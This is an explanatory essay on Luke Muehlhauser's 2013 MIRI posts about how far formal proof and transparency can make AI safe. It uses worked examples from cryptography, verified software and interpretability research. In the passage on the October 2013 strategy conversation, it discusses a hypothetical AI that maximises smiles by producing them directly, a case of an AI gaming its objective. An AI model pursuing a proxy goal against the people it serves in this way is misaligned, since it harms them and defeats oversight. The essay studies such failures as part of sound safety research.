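# Luke Muehlhauser on what formal proof and transparency can do for AI safety

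## The two 2013 posts and the question behind them

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system meets a specification, which states precisely, in a formal language, what the system must or must not do. Engineers have applied it to flight controls, pacemakers and the core software of operating systems. Verification depends on transparency, which is how well people can inspect a system and understand why it behaves as it does.

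In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published two posts on the institute's blog about how far transparency and proof could go toward making AI safe. In August he described a widespread opinion about transparency and his doubts about that opinion. In October he argued that a proof can raise confidence in a system's safety but cannot guarantee it. He wrote the October post partly to correct an impression that MIRI promised such a guarantee.

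### Muehlhauser and MIRI in 2013

Muehlhauser ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI was called the Singularity Institute until early 2013, and had divided its effort between research, training in rational thinking and an annual conference. In April 2013, it announced that other organisations had taken over the training and the conference, and that it would cut back on public outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its term for an AI whose goals and behaviour are good for humanity and stay that way as the AI improves itself (MIRI, 2013).

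MIRI's staff had practical reasons for choosing mathematics. Some of their open problems, such as working out what human values would become on reflection, were too confused to state precisely. A precisely stated problem could interest even a mathematician who did not share MIRI's worries about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers read and commented on one draft result within hours of MIRI posting it. By July the institute had released six papers that year, as Muehlhauser reported in MIRI's *Greetings from the Executive Director* (2013).

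He left in June 2015 for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. He is its managing director for AI governance and international policy, according to its staff page.

### Why MIRI wanted proofs

MIRI's interest in proof followed from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom, 2014) describes how an AI as good as people at designing AI systems might improve itself, with each improvement making it better at finding the next. People might soon be no more able to negotiate with it than chimpanzees are with people. Its designers would then have little chance of correcting a mistake in its goals.

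Ordinary trial and error has a limited role here. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, distinguished failed plans from failed changes to the AI's own code. If a plan fails, the AI can revise its model of the world and try again. But it might also make a million successive changes to its own code, all of which must avoid catastrophe. If each change has an independent chance *p* of ruining the AI's goals, the chance that *n* changes all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a million, that chance is about 37 per cent for a million changes and about one in 22,000 for ten million.

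In June 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the MIRI research fellow who had done most to develop Friendly AI theory, posted a draft paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, and explained his reason for using "something-like-proof". Testing a modified program on sample problems leaves some risk with every change. A proof is only as strong as its axioms, but if they are true, each further step of reasoning adds no significant risk. Proof would replace a million small risks with one larger risk, that the axioms are false. Yudkowsky thought the method suited self-modification because a computer chip, unlike the world outside it, is almost perfectly predictable.

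All of this assumes an AI that rewrites itself in steps clean enough to reason about. A reader of the draft objected that there were so many possible models of self-improving AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to matter, and that one might as well model it on the Chinese economy. Yudkowsky answered that even a wrong first formalisation lets researchers state exactly what they cannot yet do, and he had already warned that the paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". That is a decent defence of the paper as a place to start, but it gives no reason to expect that the first AGI will be the kind of system the paper models.

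### Testing, proof and a sorting routine

The alternative to looking inside a system is black-box testing, which checks the system using only its inputs and outputs. Muehlhauser announced his August post on the forum LessWrong in *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, where a commenter illustrated the difference with quicksort, a standard routine for putting a list in order. Quicksort picks one item as a "pivot", moves smaller items to one side of it and larger items to the other, and then repeats this on each side. For a shuffled list of *n* items, the work grows roughly in proportion to *n* log *n*. A tester tries the routine on 1,000 large random lists, and it sorts every one quickly. An attacker then examines how the program works and designs a list on which the work grows as *n*².

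For example, the simplest version of quicksort always takes the first item as its pivot. If the list is already in order, no item is smaller than the pivot, so each round puts only the pivot in its final place. Sorting a million items then takes about 500 billion comparisons, compared with some 28 million for a shuffled list. Random tests will practically never produce such a list, but anyone who reads the line of code that picks the pivot can construct one.

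Now suppose the specification requires the routine to return the same items in ascending order for every list. Tests cannot establish this, because there are infinitely many lists. A proof can, by reasoning about what each step of the code does. Quicksort meets this specification but is still open to the attack, because the specification does not mention time. The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want to happen in the world, and it matters far more for AI than for sorting. If the engineers add a time limit proportional to *n* log *n*, they will be unable to complete the proof, and investigating why will lead them to the choice of pivot.

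Another comment in the discussion called the example unfair, because black-box testing need not be random and a serious tester would soon find inputs that make quicksort perform badly. That is true of quicksort, whose bad cases are well known, but a tester who thinks of trying a sorted list is using knowledge of how such routines work inside. Nobody has that knowledge for a new, complicated and opaque system. Transparency itself also drew a complaint that variable names and comments in source code suggest to reviewers what a passage is for, and so keep them from noticing what it does. This complaint applies to people reading code, but much less to software that checks a formal proof, because the names of variables don't affect the check.

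### What Muehlhauser set out to do in each post

Muehlhauser published *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* on 25 August 2013. It deals with systems whose failure can cause death, injury or serious damage. He presented its main content as "one common view" because he found it hard to say what the field's consensus was. On this view, black-box testing gives some confidence and transparency makes further checks possible, but many of the most useful AI methods are among the least transparent. Systems that reason by explicit logical rules are supposed to be easier to inspect than systems that learn statistically from data. Muehlhauser tentatively suggested that people who want reliable AI could invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways of making opaque ones more transparent. He then questioned the common view, asking whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would still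 be easy to understand, whether a system's type really predicts its transparency, and how much depends on the quality of the interface through which people inspect it. In his note on LessWrong he invited readers to say which parts of the view were wrong, so the ranking of logical above statistical methods should not be quoted as his own settled opinion.

In *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, posted on 3 October 2013, Muehlhauser discussed encryption schemes that cryptographers call "provably secure", then software that engineers call "provably safe", and finally Friendly AI. In each case, he argued, people can never be completely certain that the specification captures everything they care about, or that the proof contains no error. But he argued that proofs offer more confidence than people could otherwise have, all else being equal, and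 that they complement testing. He thought this extra confidence would be very valuable for a self-improving AGI, which he called a "world-critical system".

He also summarized MIRI's message in a slogan, saying that if we prove it correct, it might work, and "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." The examples in the post support only the first half, that proof is not enough. The claim that proof is necessary rests on the earlier argument about a million self-modifications, which depends on assumptions about what an AGI will be like. Muehlhauser softened the demand in a footnote, where he wrote that MIRI did not expect to have to verify an entire AGI, and that perhaps only the top layer of control would be open to proof.

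### The phrase "provably friendly"

The impression that MIRI promised certainty was several years old by then. Ben Goertzel (2010), an AGI researcher and former director of research at the institute, attributed to it the "Scary Idea" that building advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design would very probably end the human race. In January 2013 a LessWrong post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, referred to the institute's "own provably friendly AGI" and recommended less ambitious safety measures as a fallback. It also said in an aside that there is no such thing as 100 per cent safety, so its criticism was aimed at a standard it attributed to MIRI.

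Muehlhauser answered in a footnote to the October post. He wrote that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. Critics often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AGI, but Muehlhauser had found no example of Yudkowsky using those words. He added that if Yudkowsky had used them, he had probably meant proofs about the AGI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world.

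On 16 October 2014 Muehlhauser added four passages that a reader had sent him. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" in a post without explaining it, and had written in a comment of a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". That December he described "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" as part of the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. In the clearest passage, from a mailing list in September 2005, he compared such self-modifications to the design of computer processors. Nobody can prove a processor design correct by brute search, but people can choose the intermediate steps and let a machine verify them. He said that a proof is not certain, because the axioms might be inconsistent. The advantage of a proof is that, if the axioms are consistent, ten thousand steps are as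 reliable as ten.

The additions weaken the footnote's first defence. "Provably correct Friendly AI" is so close to "provably friendly AI" that critics could reasonably read it as a promise. But the older texts support Muehlhauser on what was being promised. Yudkowsky wrote in *What I Think, If Not Why*, also from December 2008, that the guarantee he wanted covered the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions "rather than external consequences". Yudkowsky and colleagues made the same point in 2010 using the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Inspecting the program could not show that it would win, but might show that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. MIRI did hope for strong guarantees about what an AI would try to do, which is ambitious, but it did not claim it could prove that the results would be good.

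### The conversation of October 2013

On 27 October, about three weeks after the second post, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky argued about MIRI's strategy with three sympathetic critics. They were Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics, also at Stanford, and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic (MIRI, 2014). The published transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, is an edited paraphrase of what they said.

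Yudkowsky opened by saying that an AGI project would need to have worked with great concern for safety "from the ground up". He knew of no technique that could turn a powerful system built out of arbitrary parts into a Friendly AI. Muehlhauser then compared this with autopilot software, though he called the analogy imperfect. He said that engineers who want guarantees about a system's behavior choose a very different architecture from engineers who want to solve a problem with as little design effort as possible. He thought the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which nobody who had thought about safety from the beginning would build.

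Steinhardt was not convinced that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development they can add it. Amodei pointed to visual perception systems, which were not designed with safety in mind and whose builders could not say exactly how they worked inside. He doubted that including one would necessarily make an AI dangerous. Yudkowsky largely conceded the example. He was content to put a well-understood learning algorithm for vision inside a Friendly AI, so long as it only formed beliefs and made no decisions. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions and, above all, in the parts that modify the system. The two sides disagreed mainly about whether anyone could make an AGI safe after assembling it, and less about whether it could contain machine learning.

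They differed more sharply over what could replace proof. Steinhardt favoured statistical guarantees, which rest on how often a system has behaved well. Yudkowsky said he trusted such a guarantee only for further cases drawn from the same source as the tests, and that a superintelligent AI would act in circumstances no test had sampled. His example was an AI that makes people happy as long as pleasing them is the only way to make them smile. Once it can produce smiles directly, it fills the world with smiling faces, and its earlier good record gives no warning of this. Amodei and Steinhardt found such a brittle design implausible.

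Muehlhauser himself favored a wider mix of methods. He compared the task to sending a robot to Mars, where engineers test some parts statistically, prove certain properties of the system and add spare hardware in case of faults. Steinhardt objected that space is an unusually easy environment "because there's not that much stuff" in it. Muehlhauser agreed, and took it to mean that a superintelligence would need far more work. He added that engineers who verify software agents today prove properties of some core parts of the decision-making, but "they can't formally verify against the universe".

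## What a proof of security or safety establishes

In the October post on MIRI's blog, Muehlhauser started with cryptography, where researchers often call an encryption scheme "provably secure". The proof is usually a security reduction, which shows that anyone able to break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that people assume is hard. Muehlhauser's example was a method that the computer scientist Michael Rabin described in 1979 for signing documents, and that textbook writers later turned into an encryption scheme. A reader can check every step by hand using small numbers.

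### The assumption under Rabin's proof

The owner of the key picks two large prime numbers, keeps them secret and publishes their product *n*. To encrypt a message, written as a number smaller than *n*, a sender squares it and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*. For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, then *n* = 77. The message 20 becomes the encrypted message, or ciphertext, 15, because 20² = 400 = 5 × 77 + 15.

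To decrypt it, the owner looks for the square roots of 15, meaning the numbers below 77 whose squares leave a remainder of 15 when divided by 77. This is easy for someone who knows the primes, 7 and 11. Dividing 15 by 7 leaves 1, whose roots for 7 are 1 and 6. Dividing 15 by 11 leaves 4, whose roots for 11 are 2 and 9. Each pairing of a root for 7 with a root for 11 matches exactly one number below 77, and the four pairings give 13, 20, 57 and 64. The owner then has to work out which of the four the sender meant, for instance because only one reads as sensible text.

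An eavesdropper who doesn't know the primes needs some other way to find a root, and Rabin proved that any such way would also factor *n*. Suppose someone has a program that takes a ciphertext and returns one of its roots. They choose 20, square it to get 15, and run the program on 15. The program receives only 15, so its answer cannot depend on which of the four roots they chose. If it returns 20, or 57 (which is 77 − 20), they have learned nothing and try again with a new number. If it returns 64, they can calculate 64² − 20² = (64 − 20)(64 + 20) = 44 × 84. That product is a multiple of 77, though neither 44 nor 84 is, so 44 must share a prime with 77. The greatest common divisor of 44 and 77, which a computer can find quickly even for very large numbers, is 11. If the program returns 13, the same method gives the prime 7. Each attempt works half the time, so the chance that twenty attempts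 all fail is about one in a million.

Breaking the scheme is therefore at least as hard as factoring, but the proof doesn't show that factoring is hard. All public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt with a published key, has this limit. *Intractable Problems in Cryptography* (Koblitz and Menezes, 2010) pointed out that an unconditional proof of security for any public-key scheme would also prove P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Muehlhauser concluded that "proof" means something different here from what it means in the rest of mathematics, where a proof goes back to axioms. This slightly overstates the difference, because the reduction is an ordinary theorem of the form "if factoring is hard, then this scheme is hard to break". The phrase "provably secure" misleads people because it leaves out that condition.

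The theorem's value depends on the problem it assumes is hard. Mathematicians have studied some problems, such as factoring, for centuries, but Koblitz and Menezes complained that designers often invent a contrived problem to suit their scheme. Sometimes this problem is little more than the task of breaking the scheme with the cryptographic vocabulary removed, so a reduction to it assumes what it should prove. A reduction to a well-studied problem does help, because researchers can concentrate on attacking that problem instead of hundreds of separate schemes. Muehlhauser noted that reductions can still be useful.

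The cryptographer Matthew Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, wrote that public-key cryptography depends on a handful of problems, and that too few people have worked on them for anyone to be certain that no better attacks exist. He was commenting on Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack that an AI model found on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody had yet deployed. HAWK relies on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack roughly halves HAWK's security measured in bits, so a task meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴. According to Green, the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

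In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The companies named no algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which hardness assumptions, if any, have failed. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards meant to withstand quantum computers, which use different mathematics. Those standards also rest on unproved assumptions. The companies wrote that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". The evidence for the assumptions behind a security proof is therefore a record of failed attacks, which is much the same kind of evidence as a tester gets without seeing inside a system.

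### Attacks that the specification leaves out

A security proof must also specify what the attacker can do. Rabin's proof covers an attacker who sees the public key and some ciphertexts. Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption system, soon pointed out that an attacker might trick the key's owner into decrypting a ciphertext the attacker chose.

The owner then does the job of the root-finding program in the proof. The attacker squares 20 and sends 15. The owner decrypts it and, unable to tell which root the attacker started from, replies with 64. The attacker computes the greatest common divisor of 64 − 20 and 77, gets 11, and has factored *n*. From then on the attacker can read every message that anyone encrypts with that key, including old ones. Rabin's theorem is still true, and the attack follows directly from its proof, which gives a method for turning decrypted messages into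 the secret primes.

One repair asks senders to repeat the last 64 bits of each message, so that the owner can recognise the intended root and return only that one. This protects against a realistic attack, because an attacker who follows the rule gets back only the number they already had. But the proof no longer applies, because a program that returns only roots with the repeated pattern doesn't help anyone factor *n*.

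Koblitz and Menezes gave an example of the same weakness in a simple version of ElGamal, another public-key scheme. It hides a message *M* by adding a mask to it, and breaking the scheme from the ciphertext alone is provably as hard as solving a well-known problem. Suppose Cynthia intercepts Bob's encrypted bid for a contract with Alice. She adds a random quantity *T* to the ciphertext and sends it to Alice, claiming that it is an old message of her own that she has lost. Because the ciphertext no longer matches Bob's, Alice's computer decrypts it and returns *M* + *T*. Cynthia subtracts *T* and reads the bid.

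Cryptographers responded by writing such attacks into the specification. Under "chosen-ciphertext security", the attacker may have any ciphertext decrypted except the one they want to read, and must still learn nothing useful about that one. Koblitz and Menezes praised a later version of ElGamal whose designers proved that it meets this stronger requirement, assuming only that a much-studied problem is hard to solve and that a scrambling function is ideal. So people can improve a specification, but here they did so after somebody had thought of the attack.

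Muehlhauser also cites Daniel Bleichenbacher, who in 1998 broke an early version of RSA encryption by sending altered ciphertexts and studying the resulting error messages. The attack shows how much an attacker can learn from a detail that designers thought harmless, but it is a weak example of a proof falling short, since nobody has proved that breaking RSA is as hard as factoring. Side-channel attacks, another of his examples, fit his argument better. A computer uses power and gives off radiation as it decrypts, and attackers have sometimes recovered secrets by analysing these traces statistically. Security proofs usually treat decryption as a calculation with only an input and an output, so they don't account for these physical effects.

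### Errors in the proof itself

Muehlhauser's last point about cryptography was that published proofs are sometimes wrong. In *Ordered Multisignatures and Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signatures, with Applications to Secure Routing*, Boldyreva, Gentry and colleagues (2007) proposed two ways for several parties, such as the routers that pass on internet traffic, to combine their digital signatures into one short signature. In *Universal Forgery of the Identity-Based Sequential Aggregate Signature Scheme*, Hwang, Lee and Yung (2009) showed that, in the identity-based scheme, anyone who had seen two of a signer's signatures could forge the signer's signature on any message. Muehlhauser named the other scheme by mistake. Koblitz and Menezes had made the same mistake and corrected it in August 2010, so he probably took it from an uncorrected version of their work.

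The reduction was correct. It showed that anyone who could forge a signature could also solve a new problem, called M-LRSW. In this problem, the solver sends a number *m* to a black box and gets back three quantities: *X* = *mrU* + *S*, *Y* = *rV* + *S* and *Z* = *rP*. Here *U*, *V* and *P* are public, *S* is a fixed secret, and *r* is a random number that changes each time. The solver must produce a valid set of three for some number *m*′ that they never sent. To support the assumption that this is hard, Boldyreva and colleagues gave a four-page proof that any method using only the basic operations would take about √*p* steps, where *p* is a very large prime. For the sizes they had in mind, that is around 2⁸⁰.

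Hwang and colleagues needed two questions. They sent *m*₁ and *m*₂, then looked for weights *β*₁ and *β*₂ such that

*β*₁ + *β*₂ = 1 and *β*₁/*m*₁ + *β*₂/*m*₂ = 1/*m*′.

A school pupil could solve these two linear equations with two unknowns. To get the new *X*, the solver divides each *X* by its own *m*, takes the weighted sum of the two results, and multiplies it by *m*′. The new *Y* and *Z* are just weighted sums. The secret *S* then appears exactly once in the new *X* and once in the new *Y*, as the rules require, although the solver never learns *S*.

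Koblitz and Menezes traced the mistake to the four-page proof's model of the attacker. Boldyreva and colleagues had allowed for an attacker who asks questions and waits for a lucky coincidence, but had forgotten one who might "solve an equation or two". They withdrew the scheme and published a corrected version with a new assumption and a new proof.

This example combines two of Muehlhauser's points, because the faulty proof concerned the assumption and not the reduction. *Security Analysis of the Unrestricted Identity-Based Aggregate Signature Scheme* (2014) describes a case where only the reduction failed. The designers of a related scheme had claimed a reduction to a standard problem. The paper presents an efficient forgery and identifies a serious flaw in the security proof, but neither makes the standard problem easier to solve.

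### What machine checking changes

Computers can now catch many errors of this kind. Barthe, Fagerholm and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Analysis of Cryptographic Assumptions in Generic Group Models*, built a tool that takes a hardness assumption like M-LRSW and looks for either an attack or a proof that no attack using only the basic operations can succeed. It found attacks on M-LRSW and another published assumption, and it proved that the older problem on which M-LRSW was modelled is hard in this limited sense. The tool does not consider special features of the numbers involved, so an attack that exploits them could still succeed.

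A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle is more general. It checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. This supports Yudkowsky's 2005 remark about long proofs. If each step of a proof had an independent 0.01 per cent chance of containing an error, a ten-step proof would have a 99.9 per cent chance of being sound, but a 10,000-step proof would have only about a 37 per cent chance (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). Errors build up in this way when people check proofs, because they get tired and skip steps. Machine checking removes this build-up, although the checker itself might have a bug.

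People still have to decide whether they proved the right statement. Green wrote that Lean proofs of new attacks depend heavily on how someone formulates the theorem, and that checking this often takes human experts. Lean would have rejected the proof about M-LRSW, but it would have accepted Rabin's theorem without making the owner who decrypts 15 for a stranger any safer.

Checking that a formal statement matches the informal one is usually much less work than checking its proof. A commenter on Scott Aaronson's post *A far-off dream* would much rather check the statement of the Poincaré conjecture this way, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces, than check Grigori Perelman's proof of it. But mathematicians already agree on what the conjecture means, whereas there is no agreed informal statement of what it would mean for an AI to be good for humanity.

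### From security to safety to friendliness

When Muehlhauser extended his argument from encryption to safety-critical software and then to Friendly AI, he kept his points about incomplete specifications and faulty proofs. He dropped his point about unproved assumptions, presumably because engineers can prove a program correct without assuming that factoring is hard. But they make other assumptions, such as that the processor will carry out each instruction as its manual describes. A proof about an AGI would also need assumptions about its hardware, and perhaps about the people and machines it deals with, so omitting this point makes his case look weaker than it is.

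He thought friendliness much harder to specify than security or safety because it "involves a heavy dose of philosophy", at which humans are "notoriously bad". This is a brief argument for a large claim, but the history of cryptography gives it some support. Rabin's specification concerned a single operation on numbers, yet experts had to add to it after Rivest described his attack. Cryptographers also get a clear sign that a specification is incomplete when someone reads a secret message, whereas people may disagree about whether a specification of values has failed. If the system is a self-improving AGI, they may also have no chance to correct the specification.

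A proof could establish something narrower without a definition of friendliness. It might show, as Yudkowsky hoped, that each new version of an AI keeps the previous version's goals. The designers would still have to choose the original goals well, because an AI with this property would preserve bad goals as reliably as good ones.

### Whether an AGI without a proof "definitely won't work"

Muehlhauser did not argue in the post for the second half of his slogan, that without a proof an AGI "definitely won't work", and the field he took his examples from has clear exceptions. AES, the standard cipher for bulk data since 2001, has no proof that reduces its security to a famous hard problem, yet no serious public attack has broken the full version. The attack that Anthropic's model found in July 2026 works on a version with 7 rounds of scrambling, while the full cipher has at least 10, and it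 still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations. Engineers also built standard encryption systems on RSA and used them for decades, while Rabin's scheme, which has the better proof, remained mostly in textbooks.

MIRI could reply that people can replace a broken cipher, whereas an AGI that goes wrong may not let them try again. This is a good reason to want more confidence than cryptographers usually have, but it does not show that proof is the only way to get it. The argument about a million self-modifications depends on there being a great many changes, each with its own separate risk. If an AI changes itself only a hundred times, with a one in ten thousand chance of disaster each time, the probability that all the changes go well is about 99 per cent. Many people would think a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe far too high, but it does not support the claim "definitely won't work".

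In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued for a version of the slogan. They wrote that if no mathematical proof of safety exists, malicious AGIs will very likely find and exploit the vulnerabilities. They proposed requiring even inscrutable AI systems to supply a safety proof for each action they recommend. A separate program could check the proof, so nobody would need to trust the AI that wrote it.

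Their argument is stronger when no proof of safety exists than when nobody has found one. If a system has finitely many states, checking them all would prove a safe system safe, so a finite system with no possible proof must have a flaw. But that check might take longer than the age of the universe, so engineers who lack a proof may have a safe system and no practical way to show it. The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 support the premise that capable AI systems will find weaknesses that people have missed. They also suggest that a proof with false assumptions will not keep such an attacker out, since Anthropic and OpenAI located the weaknesses in the mathematics underlying the cryptography.

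Muehlhauser's footnote about proving only the top layer of control makes the slogan harder to interpret, because the "it" that people must prove correct is then only one part of the system. This reading makes the slogan more modest and easier to believe, but it requires an argument that the unverified layers cannot cause a disaster by themselves, for instance by giving the top layer false information about the world.

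By August 2019, at least one MIRI staff member was describing proof quite differently. In a LessWrong comment, this person emphasized "strong technical insight into the system" rather than machine verification of all its important properties, and said they usually thought of formal proofs as a means to that insight. As far as they knew, Yudkowsky did not regard formal verification as especially relevant, though they added that others at MIRI might disagree. As an example of progress, they described a designer moving from "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" to a specific claim about which configurations of a neural network the training process can reach, and why none of those would work out how to kill the programmers.

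That position is easier to defend than the slogan, and Rabin's scheme illustrates it well. The theorem did not make the scheme safe to use, but anyone who understood the proof could see that decrypting a single message might reveal the key.

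## What transparency adds, and which AI systems have it

Engineers usually have to understand how a system works before they can prove much about it. In his August post on MIRI's blog, Muehlhauser asked which kinds of AI people can understand by looking inside them. He pointed out that if engineers could copy a human brain into a computer today, they could retrieve every bit of it but would still understand little of how it worked. Much the same is true of large neural networks, whose developers can read every number in them but understand little of how they work.

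Muehlhauser described a common view that understanding a system lets people reason about untested inputs, as with quicksort, and ask whether the system gets the right answers for good reasons. Suppose a program recognises lung disease from the clinic's stamp on the X-ray, because one clinic treats the sickest patients. It would do well on every test that used X-rays from the same clinics, but fail at a new hospital. Anyone who saw that it relied on the stamp would know in advance that it would fail there.

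The methods that predict best tend to be the hardest to interpret. Muehlhauser took this mainly from Nusser, who wrote in 2009 that neural networks are accurate but hard to interpret, while rule systems and decision trees are easy to understand but usually predict less well. The only comparison Muehlhauser cited was a graph of a few methods. He admitted that this was a tiny sample but thought the trend held more broadly. The trade-off was thus closer to a practitioners' rule of thumb than a measured result. For safety-critical systems, especially AGI, he thought reliability should come before capability.

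### Three families of AI methods

Muehlhauser compared machine learning, evolutionary algorithms and logic-based systems. In machine learning, a program learns how to do its task from data. His main example was the neural network, in which each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and outputs a single number. The information the network has learned is spread across all the weights, so reading them one at a time reveals very little.

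Some machine learning systems are much easier to follow. A decision tree for a pump might check whether the pressure is above 8 bar, then whether the outlet valve is closed, and then stop the motor. An auditor can trace any decision back through those checks. A Bayesian network consists of nodes, such as "fire" and "alarm", and tables that give the probability of one thing given another. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of fire, and the alarm sounds in 90 per cent of fires and 5 per cent of the time otherwise. The probability of fire when the alarm sounds is then 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent, and a reader who doubts the answer can see which numbers it depends on. Muehlhauser added that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept may be no clearer than a large neural network.

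His other exception was rule extraction. In 2005 Taylor had suggested ways to derive rules about familiar concepts from a trained neural network, so that engineers could analyse the rules formally. Muehlhauser called these methods "fairly primitive". An analysis of the rules applies to the network only as far as the two behave alike, a weakness he did not discuss.

An evolutionary algorithm makes random changes to a set of candidate designs, combines the most successful ones and repeats the process. It selects designs only for their results, so the winner may be a long program full of useless parts. Mitchell wrote in 1998 that it was sometimes almost impossible to find the part that produces the result. Muehlhauser also quoted a complaint by Fleming and Purshouse that a random search cannot guarantee a good enough result. The lack of a guarantee matters when a system evolves its answers while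 people rely on it. Otherwise, engineers can stop the search and examine the winning design as they would any other.

A logic-based AI stores its knowledge as explicit statements, usually written by hand, such as "if a patient is allergic to penicillin, do not prescribe amoxicillin". The rules of the logic determine what each statement means, so readers can check whether two statements conflict and trace a conclusion to its premises. Engineers can also apply formal verification to some of these systems. But a reader who understands the amoxicillin rule may still not know whether the program has a rule for every other drug related to penicillin.

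### Readable methods or readable networks

Muehlhauser proposed investing in both readable methods and ways to read opaque ones. He called this an opportunity for "differential technological development", which means speeding up technologies that make others safer so that these safeguards are ready in time.

In *Part 1* of a pair of blog posts on autonomous systems, the robotics engineer Alan Winfield (2017) quoted Muehlhauser's "excellent essay" on the tension between capability and transparency. He suggested that developers could avoid the black-box problem by not using neural networks. He accepted that this would slow AI down and that there was commercial and political pressure against it.

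Neural networks prevailed, and most research went into the second half of the proposal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of that research. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image-recognition network responded to edges and the deeper layers to more complex patterns. Later researchers tried to work out which calculations inside a network produce its behaviour, which became known as mechanistic interpretability. By the middle of 2024 they were applying sparse autoencoders to models with billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few items from a long list. Researchers hope that each item matches a concept people recognise. They still pursue the first half of the proposal on a smaller scale,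 for example by trying to train networks with few connections so that they are easier to read from the start.

Muehlhauser's later advice was similar. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, Muehlhauser (2023) recommended that the government fund "specific genres" of research on alignment, interpretability and model evaluation. He warned that if officials specified the genres badly, the money could widen the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can check. None of the twelve ideas was to fund an alternative to neural networks.

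### Whether transparency survives scale

Muehlhauser thought that 200 logical rules might be easier to understand than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he was not sure whether the same would hold for 100,000 rules and 100,000 nodes. Working out how the rules affect each other is harder than reading them. Among 200 rules there are 19,900 pairs that might interact, and among 100,000 rules there are about 5 billion.

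In 2014 Muehlhauser asked Gerwin Klein about transparency. Klein had led the team that verified seL4, the small core of an operating system. He said that transparency probably depends on complexity, which tends to grow with size, but that engineers can control complexity. One way is abstraction, which hides details that a reader doesn't need. The London Underground map, for example, leaves out the bends in the track and the exact positions of the stations, but passengers can still use it to find their way. Klein's team used abstraction by first proving that their code matched a much simpler description of it, and years later they proved security properties from the description alone. Proving one of these, integrity, took about a twentieth of the effort of the original proof.

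Another is modularity, or dividing a system into parts with few connections. If two components cannot communicate, engineers can check each one separately. Klein's example was a device that keeps a log which no other component may alter. Instead of examining every component that writes files, engineers could put a small filter in front of the file system to block changes to the log, and then verify only the filter.

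In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, told Muehlhauser that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but that the tools for proving things about them "do not scale so well". His group therefore kept the rule-based part of a system as small as possible. He hoped that a good logical language would reduce a problem with 100,000 nodes to 1,000 rules, or even 100.

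Both men were describing systems that people deliberately divide into parts. Klein could rely on the simpler description because his team had designed the kernel with verification in mind. Training divides up a neural network in whatever way lowers its error, so researchers have to look for modules and may not find any they can use. The two answers are good evidence that careful design can keep a large program understandable, but they don't show whether people can understand a large network that nobody designed in detail.

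### What the parts mean, and who is looking

Muehlhauser also doubted that people can judge how transparent a system is from its type, since engineers can express the same probabilistic model in logic or as a Bayesian network. He suggested that a Bayesian network at least lets people query what it "believes". In the LessWrong discussion of the MIRI post, a commenter objected that this works only if the network has a node for exactly what people mean and they know which node it is. Another replied that people can also ask about combinations that have no node of their own, such as the probability of *A* given *B*. That is true, but they still need to know what *A* and *B* stand for.

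The same difficulty affects work on neural networks. Barez and colleagues gave the example of labelling part of a model a "borzoi detector" (a borzoi is a breed of dog). Researchers partly choose the label, and a different description might fit the same evidence. So a system's type is only a rough guide to its transparency. Decision trees are usually readable because people choose what each question is about, and a tree with questions about thousands of unnamed measurements would be much less readable.

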